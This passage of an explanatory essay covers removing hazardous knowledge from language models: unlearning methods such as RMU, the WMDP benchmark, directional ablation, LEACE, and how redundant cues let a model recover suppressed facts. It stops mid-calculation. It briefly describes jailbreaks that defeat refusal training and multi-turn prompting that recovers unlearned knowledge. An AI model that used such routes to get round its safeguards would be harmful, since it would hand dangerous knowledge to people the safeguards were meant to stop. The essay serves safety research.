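# Redundant cues and the limits of removing dangerous knowledge from language models

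## Hazardous knowledge in language models and the ways to remove it

A large language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It learns many facts from the writing it is trained on, including some that could help a person build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers try to remove this hazardous knowledge either by training the model further so that it forgets, which is called machine unlearning, or by deleting a part of its internal signal that carries the knowledge. Researchers don't yet fully know whether either approach holds up when the model can reach the same information another way, from another hint in the prompt or from related facts it still has. Finding out requires some idea of where a model stores its knowledge.

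### Weights, activations and directions

A language model stores all its knowledge in its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. It uses the weights to compute a new set of numbers, called activations, for each prompt.

A language model splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the standard account, which *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out, each component of a layer takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Some components, the attention heads, also use the vectors of earlier tokens, which moves information from one token to another. After the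 last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. Because all components add to the same residual stream, many of them can contribute to one piece of information.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) warn policymakers in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can find and delete a single item in a model's weights the way one deletes a row from a database. The model's activations, which are vectors, are easier to interpret. A vector of two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, and a vector of several thousand is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a line in this space along which some concept varies.

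*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a well-known example in which researchers found a direction in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active at any reference to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers forced the activation to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it said it was the bridge. This showed that the direction affected what the model wrote, as well as being active when the bridge was mentioned.

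Sentiment, meaning whether a text is favorable or unfavorable, is a plainer example. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) averaged the activations for positive adjectives and for negative ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. Four other methods gave similar results. A direction fitted on 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives could even be used to identify the sentiment of words in the opening of Harry Potter in French.

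### Deleting a direction

Directional ablation removes from every activation its component along one chosen direction. Write the activation as x and the direction as r, a vector of length one. Then

x' = x − (x·r) r

Here x·r is the dot product, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. It measures how far x extends along r, so subtracting that much of r from x leaves a vector that does not extend along r.

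A two-dimensional example shows this. Let r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and let x = (5, 5). The dot product is 3 + 4 = 7, the part to subtract is 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6), and x' = (0.8, −0.6). A second activation, (2, 1), has a dot product of 2 with r, so the part to subtract is (1.2, 1.6), and the result is again (0.8, −0.6). The two activations differed only along r, perhaps because one came from a glowing review and the other from a lukewarm one, and the ablation removes that difference from the input to every later layer.

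A third activation, (1, 7), becomes (−2.72, 2.04). It differed from the others both along r and perpendicular to r, and the perpendicular difference remains. If glowing reviews also tend to differ from bad ones perpendicular to r, the model can still tell them apart.

The image model in *From Edges to Depth* (2026), a study of how such a model encodes distance, has activations of 768 numbers, so ablating one direction leaves 767 dimensions unchanged. The study repeats the ablation with ten random directions as a control, to check whether any direction would do as much damage as the chosen one. After an ablation at one layer, later layers can write the component back in, so the experiment in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) projects the same direction out at all 80 layers of a language model. The targeted behavior, a tendency of replies to derail, still did not disappear. Nine derailed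 replies remained in one half of the experiment and five in the other.

Attempts to remove sentiment have also been only partly successful. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying movie reviews. Nearly half of that loss came from ablating the direction at commas alone. Commas have no sentiment of their own, but the model had stored the sentiment of the preceding words there. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), a later study, looks for sentiment information beyond this shared direction and treats the way a word is used as a source of it. Mathematical guarantees that a concept has been removed from the activations hold only against specified kinds of predictor.

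### Why developers want the knowledge out

Developers usually guard against misuse with refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The model still has the knowledge, however, and people have found many prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get it to answer anyway. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The WMDP Benchmark* that developers should remove the knowledge itself, a process called unlearning, before deploying a model, so that a successful jailbreak has nothing to reveal. Developers can also filter hazardous text out of the training data beforehand. The argument for unlearning is good if it really removes the knowledge, but if it only makes the knowledge harder to reach, it has the same weakness as refusal training.

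Removing hazardous knowledge also takes it away from people who would use it legitimately, since much of it is dual-use. A fact about computer intrusion helps a network's defender as much as its attacker. Li and colleagues therefore suggest giving ordinary users the unlearned model and letting vetted researchers keep access to the original.

Unlearning itself started from privacy law. European rules give people a right to have their data erased, and computer scientists asked how to honor it without building a model again from nothing. From that work come two terms. The forget set is the material a model is trained to lose, and the retain set is the material it is trained to keep. Most methods for language models minimize a weighted sum of two losses, a loss being a number that training pushes down:

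total loss = a × (loss on the forget set) + b × (loss on the retain set)

The first term damages the model's performance on the forget set, and the second keeps its performance on everything else steady. Both terms operate on samples of text rather than directly on facts, and the developer hopes that the effect spreads from the samples to all the knowledge they represent.

### The WMDP benchmark

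Developers need a test to know whether a removal has worked. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published in 2024, soon became a standard test. It consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each question has four options, so guessing yields an average accuracy of 25%. The model's answer is whichever of the four letters gets the highest score as the next token.

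The questions are proxies because a public list of truly dangerous questions would itself be a hazard. They cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, borders on it or forms a component of it. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question, and anything an expert flagged as sensitive was removed. To check whether the proxies were a fair substitute, Li and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. A model scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

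Li and colleagues are cautious about high scores, because a model can know the separate facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan. They are more confident about low scores, which they take as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help. Reports of successful removal rely mostly on this second inference, but it is the weaker of the two, because a model can fail a question for reasons other than ignorance.

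### RMU

In the same paper, Li and colleagues introduced an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU trains on the model's activations at one chosen layer, whereas most earlier methods trained on its outputs.

Before training starts, the developer draws a random vector u and fixes it. The developer also keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. The forget loss is

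L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of ‖new activation − c·u‖²

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector and c is a number that sets how large the target should be. Pushing this loss down drives the activation for every token of hazardous text toward the same large, meaningless vector. Li and colleagues reasoned from their experiments that later layers have trouble processing activations inflated in this way. The retain loss is

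L_retain = average over retain-set tokens of ‖new activation − original activation‖²

and it keeps the activations for harmless text where they were. Training minimizes L_forget + α·L_retain, with α setting the balance, and it changes the weights of only three layers: the chosen one and the two before it.

Li and colleagues used biology papers and computer-security documents as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They had also collected harmless text from the same fields, but found that the method worked better when the retain set was quite different from the forget set, since training on closely related text could restore the knowledge that had just been removed. This was an early hint that related text carries some of the same information.

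The table gives accuracy in percent before and after RMU for the three models they tested. MMLU is a broad examination of general knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

RMU outperformed the three other methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B, which either left most of the biology score intact or seriously harmed general ability. But RMU also sharply lowered scores on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, the subjects closest to the knowledge it was meant to remove.

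It is easy to take RMU for a kind of directional ablation, and it is nothing of the sort. Ablation deletes a direction that carries a concept. RMU pushes activations toward a random vector that has no particular relation to any concept. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, prove that in a space of many dimensions a random vector is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any given concept direction. For activations of 4,096 numbers their bound gives at least a 98.8% chance that the overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays below 0.05. (The proof assumes a vector equally likely to point anywhere. RMU's own u has no negative entries, so the result fits it only loosely.)

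Dang and colleagues also trained models with a forget loss that does imitate ablation. Its target is the original activation minus a multiple of its component along a chosen direction. On Zephyr-7B, a random direction lowered the WMDP score only from 54.4% to 50.2%. A direction for truthfulness lowered it to 32.9%, while MMLU fell from 58.4% to 52.0%. Truthfulness is distinct from knowledge of biology or computer security, so a large fall on WMDP can evidently come from disturbing something other than the hazardous facts.

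### Refusal, suppression, removal and never having learned

Four conditions can look the same from the outside because in each one the model does not supply a fact when someone asks for it. Suppose a model's training data included the statement that the lighthouse on Orrin, an invented island, is green.

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a kind of request but doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer it, so a model trained to refuse questions about lighthouses still contains the facts about them.

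Suppression goes further and stops the model from outputting the fact. The model may answer "white" or produce nonsense, but its weights still hold "green". In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) tested Llama-3-8B after applying negative preference optimization, a method that makes the forget set's answers less probable. The model got 24.9% of the WMDP biology questions right, about what guessing would give. When it answered wrongly, Pan and Wang told it so and removed the option it had chosen. Guessing among the remaining three options would be right a third of the time. The model was right 60% of the time, which is hard to explain unless much of the knowledge was still there.

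Removal means that the weights no longer hold the fact, so no prompt can elicit it and no inspection of the activations can find it. Removal can be partial: the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a level between suppression and true forgetting, at which the internal trace of the knowledge is weaker but may still allow some recovery. Removal is also hard to demonstrate, because a failed search shows only that one method did not find the fact. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right answers off the activations of RMU models, and these did only slightly better than chance. They took this as a sign that RMU does more than mask the information, but conceded that because it alters just three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Later work has mostly agreed that RMU obfuscates knowledge. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*,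 class RMU as obfuscation and describe WMDP as a measure of suppressed capability, and *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) reports the same criticism of unlearning methods in general.

In the remaining condition, the model never learned the fact, because the sentence about the lighthouse was absent from its training data. It may still work out the correct answer, "green", if it has read that every lighthouse in that archipelago is green.

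Researchers judge removal against a never-taught model, one trained in the same way but without the target knowledge, rather than against total ignorance. An ideal removal would make the original model indistinguishable from the never-taught one. If the unlearned model does better than the never-taught model on questions about the target knowledge, it has kept some of that knowledge. If it does worse, or answers in gibberish where the never-taught model would make a fluent guess, it has been damaged in some other way. As Yoon and colleagues point out, a lower score on the forget set is therefore not always better.

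What to leave out of the comparison model's training depends on the goal. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that share a name. Suppose the training data contains many circles, and the forget set contains two of them. A model trained without those two will still recognize circles because it learned from the others. Triantafillou and colleagues call this goal untraining, and it is acceptable for a privacy request. It would be a failure for a dangerous subject, where the right comparison is a model that never saw any circle. They would reserve the term unlearning for the attempt to match that model. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve it for almost the opposite case, the deletion of a precisely specified set of data. The two groups agree on the more important point, that a claim of removal means little until its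 maker says which comparison model it refers to.

For hazardous knowledge in a large model, the comparison model, trained without the hazardous texts, is mostly hypothetical. Training one costs as much as training the original, and nobody can list every passage that touches on a subject such as virology. Triantafillou and colleagues add that some abilities arise from so many different examples that no natural subset of the data corresponds to them. Experimenters get around this by using invented facts. TOFU, for example, is a benchmark built on profiles of fictitious people, so experimenters know exactly which texts the model learned each fact from and can train a second model without them.

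## What redundant cues are and why they might defeat a removal

Suppose a developer removes the fact that Orrin's lighthouse is green, and the model can no longer recall it. A user then asks whether the lighthouse is green or white, and mentions that sailors have trouble seeing it against the pine forest. The model can infer the color from the remark about the pines, which makes that remark a cue. A cue is any input or stored knowledge from which a model can infer a given piece of information. Cue redundancy means that several cues each carry the same information, so the model loses little of it when one cue is removed.

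The cues may all be in the prompt. For example, the user might mention both the pines and a harbormaster's order for green paint. A removal can't delete what a user types, and a never-taught model could use the same hints. A right answer therefore counts against the removal only if the unlearned model gives it more often than the never-taught one.

Redundancy can also arise inside the network, when the activations encode the same information in several directions, at several tokens or in several layers. Tigges and colleagues, for example, found sentiment encoded at commas. Stored facts can overlap too. If a lighthouse's color is removed, a model can still deduce it if it retains the facts that the lighthouse is in the archipelago and that every lighthouse there is green. Such a chain of retained facts is a supporting path to the removed fact.

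### How much the cues overlap

Mutual information measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit. If green and white are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty about the color is 1 bit. A cue that points to the right color 80% of the time leaves

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits

of uncertainty, so the cue carries 0.28 bits of information about the color.

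The total information that two cues carry together is not enough to predict what removing one of them will do. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two letters. If one letter holds an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, the reader needs both, but if both hold the same plain message, either is enough. A reader with both letters learns the same amount in each case, but burning one letter makes the message unreadable only in the first case.

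Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate such cases, now known as partial information decomposition. It splits the information that two cues, R₁ and R₂, carry about an answer S into four parts:

I(S; R₁, R₂) = redundant + unique to R₁ + unique to R₂ + synergistic

I(S; R₁) = redundant + unique to R₁

and likewise for R₂. Redundant information is available from either cue, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from the two together. Two copies of the answer are fully redundant. The textbook case of synergy is the exclusive-or, in which the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two coins lands heads. Either coin alone reveals nothing about the answer, and both together settle it.

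That makes three measurable quantities and four unknown parts, so calculating the split also requires a definition of redundancy. Williams and Beer take, for each possible answer, the least information that any one cue gives about it, and average this over the answers. Two cues that are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently give 0.46 bits in total. By this definition, 0.28 bits are redundant, 0.18 are synergistic and none are unique. The synergy comes from comparing the cues, which are right 94% of the time when they agree.

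The definition has drawn criticism since soon after it appeared. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that it does not fully capture redundancy, and Liardi and colleagues describe the best-known counterexample, in which the answer is a pair of coin tosses and each of two cues reveals a different toss. The cues have nothing in common, but the definition counts 1 bit as redundant because it compares how much information the cues carry, not what that information is. Researchers have since proposed at least 19 approaches without agreeing on one. A deeper problem arises with more than two cues. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) restates a proof that the parts can then add up to more than the whole. For example, if two cues each reveal a different coin toss and a third reveals whether the tosses differ, the three cues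 together carry 2 bits about the complete result, but the decomposition finds three separate parts of 1 bit each.

Cue redundancy doesn't need the full split. It needs only the loss from taking away one cue:

loss from cue i = I(S; all cues) − I(S; all cues except i)

Cues are redundant to the extent that this loss is smaller than the information cue i carries alone. The loss is zero for the two plain letters, but for the encrypted pair it is the entire message, even though each letter alone carries nothing. This measure subtracts synergy from redundancy, which Williams and Beer wanted to keep separate, but a developer who has disabled one cue mostly wants to know the net effect.

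### Five cues, with and without a shared channel

Suppose that five cues each point to the right one of two answers 80% of the time, that their mistakes are independent, and that the model goes with the majority. It is right whenever at least three cues are right:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 94.2%

If one cue is removed, at least three of the remaining four are right in 81.9% of cases. The vote is tied in another 15.4%, and a coin toss gets half of those right, for a total of 89.6%. The five cues together carry 0.76 bits and the remaining four carry 0.69, so removing a cue that carries 0.28 bits on its own loses only 0.07.

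The outcome of a larger removal depends on what happens to the cues it affects. They may stop contributing, so that the model uses only the remaining cues, or they may turn into noise that still influences the model's output.

| Cues lost | Accuracy if lost cues fall silent | Accuracy if lost cues become coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 1 | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| 2 | 89.6% | 82.4% |
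| 3 | 80.0% | 72.5% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

If the lost cues fall silent, a removal that disables four of the five still leaves the model right 80% of the time.

This assumes that the removal must deal with each cue separately. Suppose instead that all five cues can affect the answer only through a shared channel, a single point in the network. Cutting that one channel lowers accuracy from 94.2% to 50%, which is chance. Before the removal, the two kinds of model behave identically, so a developer can't tell from accuracy alone which kind they have.

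Small losses also compound, so a removal that looks like a failure on single questions could still hinder a long task. If a task takes twenty independent choices of this sort, a model with all five cues completes it without a mistake 30% of the time. That falls to 11% with four cues and about 1% with one.

### The precedent in fairness research

Fairness researchers met this problem earlier, in software that decides who gets a loan or sees an advertisement. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) explains that redundant encoding defeats "fairness through blindness", the practice of deleting an attribute such as sex or race from a program's data to stop the program from discriminating by it. For example, deleting a man's sex and the sex he is interested in from his social media profile almost surely doesn't hide that he is gay, because an informal study had found that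 his male friends' preferences predict it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) makes the same objection and defines redundant encodings as "ways of predicting protected attributes from other features".

Features can predict well together even if each predicts poorly alone. One website visit reveals very little about the visitor, but a browsing history contains many visits. If 101 independent cues are each right 55% of the time, their majority vote is right about 84% of the time. Dwork and colleagues add that such encodings can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows they exist, which makes it hopeless to delete them one at a time.

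Dwork and colleagues also considered a constraint on the program's decisions called statistical parity, which requires the people who receive each decision to have the same make-up as the whole population. Anyone who sees only the decisions then can't use them to single out the protected group, whatever cues the program used, because all the cues act through the decisions. But the constraint protects only the group it names. They show that an advertiser bound by parity for people with HIV could still target people with AIDS, a smaller group within the first.

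The parallel with unlearning holds only in part. A program that never receives the deleted attribute learns from the start to predict without it, and training rewards it for finding substitutes. Unlearning comes after training, when the model already has ways of using its knowledge, and it may have only one. So the fairness work is good evidence that rich data contains redundant cues, but it doesn't establish how a trained language model represents them.

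### The argument in four premises

The case that redundant cues defeat a removal runs as follows:

1. Several cues each suggest the removed information.
2. The model carries the information from those cues along separate routes, which share no step at the point of removal.
3. The removal touches only some of the routes.
4. What remains on the other routes suffices for the answer.

If all four premises hold for a particular fact, model and method of removal, the model can still produce the answer after the removal. Any of the premises could be false in a given case.

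Premise 1 fails for arbitrary facts. No other fact is a cue to the code for the lighthouse's door, so a model that loses the code has no other way to infer it. The premise is also weaker than it looks when the cues come from the same source. If five travelers copied the color from one guidebook that is right 80% of the time, the majority of their reports will also be right 80% of the time, however many of the reports survive.

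Some models respond strongly to whether reports come from separate observations. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios with conflicting reports. Repeating a report shifted the choices of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, by 2.0 percentage points, and having a second speaker pass on the same observation shifted them by 5.7. Having the second speaker report a separate observation instead shifted them by a further 58.7 points. Counting the hints in a prompt can therefore greatly overstate the number of cues.

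Premise 2 is the most doubtful. The main alternative is that the cues share a channel. They must meet somewhere, since a model computes its next token from one final vector and a cue that never affects that vector can't affect the answer. But the cues may meet only after the point of removal. They may also meet in the same vector but lie along different directions, so that ablating one direction leaves the others intact.

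The best evidence here for a shared channel comes from a study of hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen résumés and found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates between racial or gender groups. They located directions for race and gender using separate artificial scenarios, which signaled these traits through names and pronouns or stated them outright. They then moved every activation at each layer to the midpoint between the two groups along those directions, which shrank the gaps to under 2.5 points in every setting and usually to under 1.

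Karvonen and Marks also tried résumés with no name, on which the only hint of race was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college or a mostly white one. Using the race direction from the artificial scenarios reduced the bias here too, so names and colleges, though different cues, seem to feed into the same direction. Karvonen and Marks concede that a college may also signal prestige or region, and regard the success of the race direction as their strongest evidence that race was involved. But they measured the decisions, and a model can stop acting on information that its activations still hold. They also mention that other researchers had earlier tried to remove racial bias from two smaller models, but cut it by only about half, and the method carried over poorly to new prompt templates.

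Other work finds a more general overlap inside language models. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) applied a method related to Williams and Beer's decomposition to the activity of pairs of attention heads. Redundancy dominated in the early and late layers, and synergy dominated in the middle ones. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), disabling synergistic heads harms performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones, as one would expect if redundant heads can substitute for each other. But these measurements concern the heads' overall activity, so they can't show whether any particular fact has a second route. A second route might also come into use only after the removal, through self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a disabled part.

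Premise 3 fails if the removal is broad enough to reach every route to a dangerous fact. However, a removal that broad would also damage harmless knowledge, because the same routes lead to both, as RMU's damage to neighboring subjects showed. A retain loss limits this damage, but it may also protect cues that happen to appear in harmless text.

Premise 4 depends on how strong the surviving cues are, what the answer will be used for, and whether the model combines weak cues. In the five-cue example, a model that followed only its strongest cue would be right 80% of the time, whether or not the other four were present.

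### Do models pool their cues?

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, tested this with a method from research on human perception. They asked nine models to estimate the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lengths, and the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. Each model received the problem as text, as an image, and as both. The benchmark for good pooling was the weighted average

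combined estimate = w × (text estimate) + (1 − w) × (image estimate)

w = (1/σ²_text) / (1/σ²_text + 1/σ²_image)

where σ² is the variance of the model's estimates from one cue alone. The steadier cue gets the larger weight.

Llama-4 Maverick was most accurate when given both cues on all three tasks. Its error was also lower than the weighted average's, which suggests that it combines cues in a more complicated way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o gained from the second cue on two of the three tasks. GPT-5 Mini was accurate but combined the cues badly. On the winding path, its error was 0.01 from text and 0.2 from the image, on a scale where always guessing the middle of the range scores 1. If those errors stand in for σ, the image should have had a weight of about 1 in 400, but it still made the combined answers less accurate. A model like this might also keep giving weight to a cue that a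 removal had turned into noise, as in the right-hand column of the table above.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested more directly whether models pool cues or follow the stronger one. They gave four models 2,765 questions, each with a passage and an image that supported different answers, such as a description of a gray sky and a photograph of a blue one. They weakened the cues by blurring the image and replacing words in the passage, and measured each model's preference from either cue alone. From these they predicted its preference when it had both:

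log-odds = b_T × (text evidence) + b_V × (image evidence) + prior preference

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of one answer's probability to the other's, and b_T and b_V are weights fitted to each model and set of questions. Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases with at most one weakened cue and tested them on cases with two weakened cues. The formula accounted for 69% to 86% of the variation in preferences, depending on the model, while a rule that follows the more confident cue accounted for 45% to 61%. So the weaker cue's contribution adds to the stronger one's, much as in the five-cue example, where each 80% cue multiplies the odds by four and so adds log 4 to the log-odds.

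Both experiments support the idea that models pool cues, at least when there are two cues and both are in the prompt. Neither experiment tested a model that had undergone a removal, so it remains open whether a model would pool a hint in the prompt with a damaged memory in the same way. Both also measured only the models' answers, so we can't tell from them where in the network a model combines the cues.

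Models sometimes don't use a cue they can identify. In another part of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues had two sources disagree. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. When asked, Qwen3.8-27B picked out the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the track records had no effect on which source's answer it chose. GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time the records were swapped.

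Whether a model ignores a cue can also depend on the prompt. Swapping the records at first changed only 1.0% of Qwen3.5-27B's choices. Restating the relevant facts at the end of the prompt raised that to 25.6%, and organizing them by source and adding a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64.4%. A developer who sees a model ignore a surviving cue under one prompt therefore can't assume it will do so under another.

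## Erasing a concept from a model's internal representation

If two cues lie along different directions, deleting one direction may leave the other cue intact. Research on such deletions began in 2016 with an attempt to remove gender bias from representations of words. It was later called concept erasure, which means editing representations so that no one can predict a given concept from them. Researchers now know fairly well how much they must delete to keep a simple predictor from detecting the concept, but they know much less about how to stop a complicated one.

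### The gender direction in word embeddings

Early experiments used word embeddings, tables that assign each word one fixed vector learned from the contexts in which the word appears. Words with similar contexts get similar vectors, and the tables also pick up stereotypes from the text. One widely used table completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a way to remove gender bias from word vectors. They took ten gendered word pairs, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and used the main direction of the differences as the gender direction. Then they deleted the component along that direction from every word that isn't gendered by definition, such as "nurse", but kept it in words like "mother". They measured a word's bias by the size of this component, so by that measure the neutral words had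 no bias left.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that the edited word vectors still contained gender information. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, judged by the original vectors, and clustered their edited vectors into two groups without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A classifier trained on the edited vectors of 1,000 words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy, down from 98% before the edit.

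Deleting one component hardly changes the distances between most pairs of words. After the edit, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Each of those neighbors is a cue to the stereotype, and the edit removed only the most obvious cue. Gonen and Goldberg got a similar result from a second method, which trains new embeddings to concentrate gender in one coordinate that the user can drop. Their classifier was right 97% of the time on those embeddings.

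### Repeated projection

If deleting one direction doesn't remove a concept, a developer can delete more. Gonen and Goldberg, with colleagues, proposed a way to do this in 2020 called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to detect the concept from a weighted sum of a vector's entries. It then deletes the direction given by those weights and trains a new classifier on what remains, repeating this until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

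INLP stops linear classifiers from detecting a concept, but it may take many rounds, and each round deletes a direction along with whatever else varied along it. It also doesn't show how many directions a perfect edit would need to delete, which turned out to be one for a yes-or-no concept.

### LEACE and linear guardedness

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved this in *LEACE*, starting from a definition. A representation x linearly guards a concept if, for every convex loss, no predictor of the form b + Wx has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, whatever numbers b and W contain. A loss is convex if averaging two predictions never gives a worse loss than the average of their two losses. The losses people normally use to train classifiers are convex.

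Their theorem says that x linearly guards the concept exactly when every class has the same mean:

E[x | class i] = E[x] for every class i

For any linear predictor and any class, the average loss over the class is at least the loss of the average prediction, because the loss is convex. The average prediction equals the prediction at the class's mean, because the predictor is linear. If all classes have the same mean, this prediction is the same for every class, and always guessing it does at least as well as the original predictor. Conversely, if the means differ, tilting the best constant predictor slightly along the difference between them lowers the standard classification loss, so some linear predictor does better than any constant guess.

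A yes-or-no concept has only two means, and so only one difference between them:

d = mean of the "yes" activations − mean of the "no" activations

Suppose the concept raises each of 4,096 coordinates by 0.1. Deleting a thousand of the coordinates would leave most of the signal. But the difference between the two means, d, is a single vector of length 0.1 × √4096 = 6.4, and ordinary directional ablation along d makes the means equal. Every linear predictor of the concept then fails, however many coordinates carried it. Erasing a concept with k possible values requires removing at most k − 1 directions.

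This also explains why INLP needs several rounds. A trained classifier gives less weight to noisy coordinates, so its direction usually differs from d. Deleting the classifier's direction therefore leaves part of d in the representation, which the next classifier can use.

Many different edits make the means equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared change. For a yes-or-no concept its formula reduces to

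x' = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

where μ is the mean of all activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, a table of how the coordinates vary together (here assumed to have an inverse). Directional ablation uses the same vector to measure the component and to subtract it. LEACE subtracts along d but measures with Σ⁻¹d, so some of the variation along d that has nothing to do with the concept survives.

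The guarantee covers the activations used to fit the edit, at the layer where the developer applies it. It may not hold exactly for new data, whose means may differ slightly. Because later layers can rebuild an erased signal, Belrose and colleagues also apply LEACE to each layer in turn. They suggest that guarding against linear predictors may be enough for language models, since networks seem to encode many features as directions in their activations. Even if they do, two cues for the same concept may have different directions.

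### Two cues with different directions

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, both zero when a concept is absent. Cue A shifts it by (3, 0), cue B shifts it by (0, 3), and the shifts add when both cues are present. A developer who knows only about cue A fits the direction (1, 0). A developer who uses equal numbers of A prompts and B prompts gets a mean shift of (1.5, 1.5) and fits the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71).

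| Prompt contains | Before ablation | Direction fitted on A alone | Direction fitted on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Cue A | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (1.5, −1.5) |
| Cue B | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (−1.5, 1.5) |
| Both cues | (3, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |

Erasing the direction fitted on A leaves B's whole shift in place. Erasing the direction fitted on the mixture leaves shifts that average to zero, so by the theorem no linear predictor can do better than guessing on that mixture. Any weighted sum that rises for cue A falls by the same amount for cue B. But the activation's distance from (0, 0) is 2.1 with either cue and 0 with neither, so a predictor that measures this distance detects the concept every time. A language model's nonlinear layers could in principle compute it, though a trained model may not already do so.

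In the last row, where both cues are present, erasing the mixture direction removes everything, so a second cue makes the concept harder to find. A developer who tested only prompts with both cues would conclude that the erasure was complete.

The result also depends on how common each cue is in the fitting prompts. If 80% contain cue A and 20% contain cue B, the mean shift is (2.4, 0.6). Ablating that direction leaves shifts of (0.18, −0.71) for cue A and (−0.71, 2.82) for cue B. The weighted average is still zero and the theorem still holds, but the rare cue's shift keeps 97% of its length. A linear predictor tested only on prompts with cue B or no cue would easily detect cue B.

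In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in medical images. They used LEACE on embeddings of chest X-rays, vectors that hospitals might share to help diagnose collapsed lungs, to erase whether the patient had a chest tube, which was strongly associated with the diagnosis. After the erasure, a predictor that saw only the embeddings identified tubes less accurately than someone who knew only the diagnosis, a result some audits would count as a pass. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The researchers also tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities and found similar leaks within groups for all four image models.

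They prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear predictors, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that within each diagnosis, patients with and without a tube have the same mean embedding. Call this mean m₁ for patients with a collapsed lung and m₀ for the others, and let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of collapsed lungs among patients with and without a tube. The overall means of the two tube groups then differ by

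(p₁ − p₀)(m₁ − m₀)

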